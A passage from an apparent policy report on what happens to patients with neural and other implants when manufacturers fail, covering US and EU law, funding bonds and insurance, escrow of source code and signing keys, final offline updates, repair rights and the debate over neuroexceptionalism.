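The law concerns security and sets no minimum number of years for support, so a manufacturer can comply without promising new batteries, replacement remotes or an app that works on next year's phones. The FDA can act against a company that neglects security patches, but section 524B does not require the company to set money aside or hand its keys to a successor before it fails. Anyone who takes over the product and applies to market a new version would have to comply, but a buyer who wants only the patents need not do anything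 for existing users.

The component list would help a later maintainer see which parts of the software have known flaws, but it doesn't contain the source code, the human-readable instructions from which engineers build the firmware. The FDA recommends that manufacturers secure access to their own suppliers' code, for example through escrow, in which a neutral party holds the code until an agreed event, such as the supplier's failure. Patients have no equivalent protection if the manufacturer fails.

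Saver and Saver found no statute or regulation that clearly requires the FDA to consider the risk of abandonment when it judges whether an implant is safe and effective.

### The position in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to design software securely and to monitor their devices after sale. Since January 2025, a manufacturer that expects to interrupt or end the supply of a device must also normally inform the authorities and its customers at least six months ahead if this could cause serious harm. Six months would give a clinic time to stock up on remotes, but the manufacturer does not have to continue support. Because the rule refers to the supply of devices, it may not cover a company that stops maintaining implants already in patients.

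The regulation also requires EU countries to keep a bankrupt manufacturer's technical documentation available to the authorities. This is useful for an investigation, but it doesn't let a patient's clinic sign new firmware.

The EU's stronger rules on software support mostly exclude implants. Its Cyber Resilience Act will require security updates for connected products, normally for at least five years, but it exempts products covered by the Medical Device Regulation. Once the Act's main requirements take effect in December 2027, a warehouse exoskeleton may come with a firmer commitment to updates than a brain implant. The EU's 2024 right-to-repair directive covers a list of products, such as washing machines and phones, that doesn't include medical implants.

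New product liability rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They let an injured person claim compensation if a product was unsafe because the manufacturer didn't supply a necessary update that was within its control. The rules don't themselves require anyone to issue updates, and a successful claim against a bankrupt company may pay nothing. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider revision of the medical device rules, so some of these details could change.

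### Paying for support

Every remedy needs money that is still available after the company stops earning it. Saver and Saver propose that ethics boards require a trial's sponsor to post a bond, buy insurance or put funds in a separate account before the trial starts. The board could waive this requirement only with a written reason. The money would then be available even if the company no longer existed, and participants wouldn't have to sue for it.

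How much is enough depends heavily on the number of users. Suppose that keeping a design alive costs $2 million a year for engineers, test equipment and secure storage, plus $1,500 a year for each user, and that support has to last ten years. Ignoring interest and inflation:

| Users | Total cost | Cost per user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | $20.45 million | about $682,000 |
| 700 | $30.5 million | about $43,600 |
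| 10,000 | $170 million | $17,000 |

The amounts are invented, but any design with high fixed costs will show the same pattern. A full reserve is hardest to afford during an early trial, when a company is also most likely to fail. Insurance would spread the cost across companies. If one in five such companies failed and each had 30 users, an insurer would need to collect at least $4.1 million per company, or about $136,000 per user. The insurer would also need large reserves, since a slump in investment could make several companies fail in the same year.

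Money can't always buy the support a user needs. Saver and Saver accept that the few people who understand an implant may be gone, and suggest that the fund could then pay for standard treatments. This is a poor substitute for many participants, because they joined the trial after standard treatments had failed.

Neurotech Reports proposes that bankruptcy courts rank implanted patients high among the creditors and that the government help pay for orphaned patients' care. It would also give organizations that volunteer to support patients priority in obtaining the failed company's technology. That priority could matter as much as money, because a promise to patients can be dropped when the technology is sold. Companies prefer to keep their intellectual property free of such commitments, since lenders and buyers then value it more.

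### Why the code is not enough

Suppose an implant's maker has failed and an escrow agent releases the source code to a university, whose engineers find and correct a fault in it. To turn the corrected code into firmware, they still need the original compiler, probably in the same version. They also need bench units of each hardware revision for testing, and a programming device or app that can communicate with the implant. Whoever issues the new firmware would probably also become its legal manufacturer, with the duties and liability of that role.

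The implant will then reject their work because it accepts only firmware signed with the old company's key, a check that blocks a university trying to help as well as an attacker.

The signing key could go into escrow too, but who receives it matters far more than who receives the code. Many people can read the code without harming anyone, but a published signing key would let anyone make firmware that every implant of that model accepts, and no one could make the key secret again.

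Letting an organization use the key is safer than publishing it. Under the two-of-three arrangement proposed earlier for approving firmware, a hospital group and a patients' organization could still sign together after the manufacturer had gone, but every approval would need both of them. If each holder is unreachable 5% of the time, the chance that they can't act rises from 0.725% with three holders to 9.75% with two (1 − 0.95²). The remaining two should therefore use one of their first joint signatures to replace the missing holder's key.

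An escrow deposit that nobody has tested may lack a file or a password. With each release, an independent engineer could check that the deposited material alone reproduces the released firmware. The contract should name the events that trigger the handover, such as a bankruptcy filing or 30 days without a working server, and it should stop a buyer of the company's assets from simply taking the keys.

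### A final update, prepared in advance

For functions that depend on a server, the company could instead issue a final update that lets them work without it. A BCI's decoder and calibration software would run entirely on the user's computer, and permissions that the server used to renew would either become permanent or be renewed by the user's clinic.

A company in its last month may have no engineers left to write this update. It should write, test and sign the update while it is still solvent, then deposit the file with an escrow agent. This is much safer than depositing the signing key, because the file can install only that update. An implant that refuses old versions would reject a final update prepared three years earlier, so the company would have to prepare a new one with each firmware release.

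Once a final update lets an implant work without its manufacturer, the manufacturer can no longer patch or stop the device, and any undiscovered flaw may be permanent. Ideally the update would also close the long-range connections that an attacker could use to exploit such a flaw, while keeping a local link for the clinic. A final update cannot keep an AI agent running, because the agent depends on someone else's model, but it can at least make sure that the decoder works without the agent.

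### Open interfaces and the right to repair

Shared standards would make it easier for one company to take over from another. Saver and Saver recommend that the industry develop them, and give the example of batteries, which would be much simpler to replace if every manufacturer used the same ones. The same applies to connectors, chargers and the format in which a clinic's programmer exchanges data with an implant. Publishing the format needn't weaken security if the keys stay secret. But a flaw in a shared standard would affect every device that uses it, and standards adopted now won't change the connectors in people who already have implants.

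Repair rights help most where the obstacle is a missing part or manual. Since 2023, Colorado has required manufacturers of powered wheelchairs to provide owners and independent repairers with parts, tools, software and documentation. A similar law for exoskeletons would have fit Michael Straight's case, at least while the manufacturer had parts to sell. Under an exemption in US copyright rules, people may already bypass software locks to repair medical devices. But the exemption doesn't give them the signing key, so it does little for an implant that reliably rejects software without a valid signature.

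A right to repair could go further and require that each implant accept a maintainer chosen by its owner. The implant would hold a second public key, unique to that patient, and the patient could give the matching private key to a clinic. Anyone who stole that private key could access only one implant rather than thousands. Patients would need help to keep the key safe for 20 years, and a bad repair could injure them, so this would work better for restoring access to settings than for installing home-made firmware.

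### Whether special rules would hold the field back

Saver and Saver warn against "neuroexceptionalism", the idea that technology for the brain needs stricter rules than other medicine. They argue that people also grow attached to artificial limbs and heart implants, and that the Amgen participants felt abandoned when they lost access to a drug. If only makers of neural implants had to guarantee support after a trial, investors might move to products without that burden, and patients would miss out on treatments that were never developed. The requirement could also lock a company into its first design when it should be working on a better one.

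Foulkes and colleagues reply, in effect, that abandonment also deters development. Trials need volunteers, and people may refuse brain surgery if they expect the sponsor to leave them with a device that no longer works. Neither side has figures showing how many companies or volunteers would be deterred. A company has to pay for guaranteed support before it has any revenue, whereas a loss of public trust builds slowly and also hurts its competitors. A company acting alone therefore has a reason to promise too little, even if the whole field would gain from stronger promises.

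The two positions overlap, because Saver and Saver also want secured funds, provided that the rule covers every technology with a risk of abandonment. They note that most hospitals with a cardiology department can support a pacemaker, while a neural implant may need specialists even for a change of settings. The duty to secure funds could therefore depend on how badly the user would fare without the device and whether anyone except its maker can keep it working. Such a rule would apply to a drug pump that only one company can refill, and would require much less for a brain implant that any large hospital could service.
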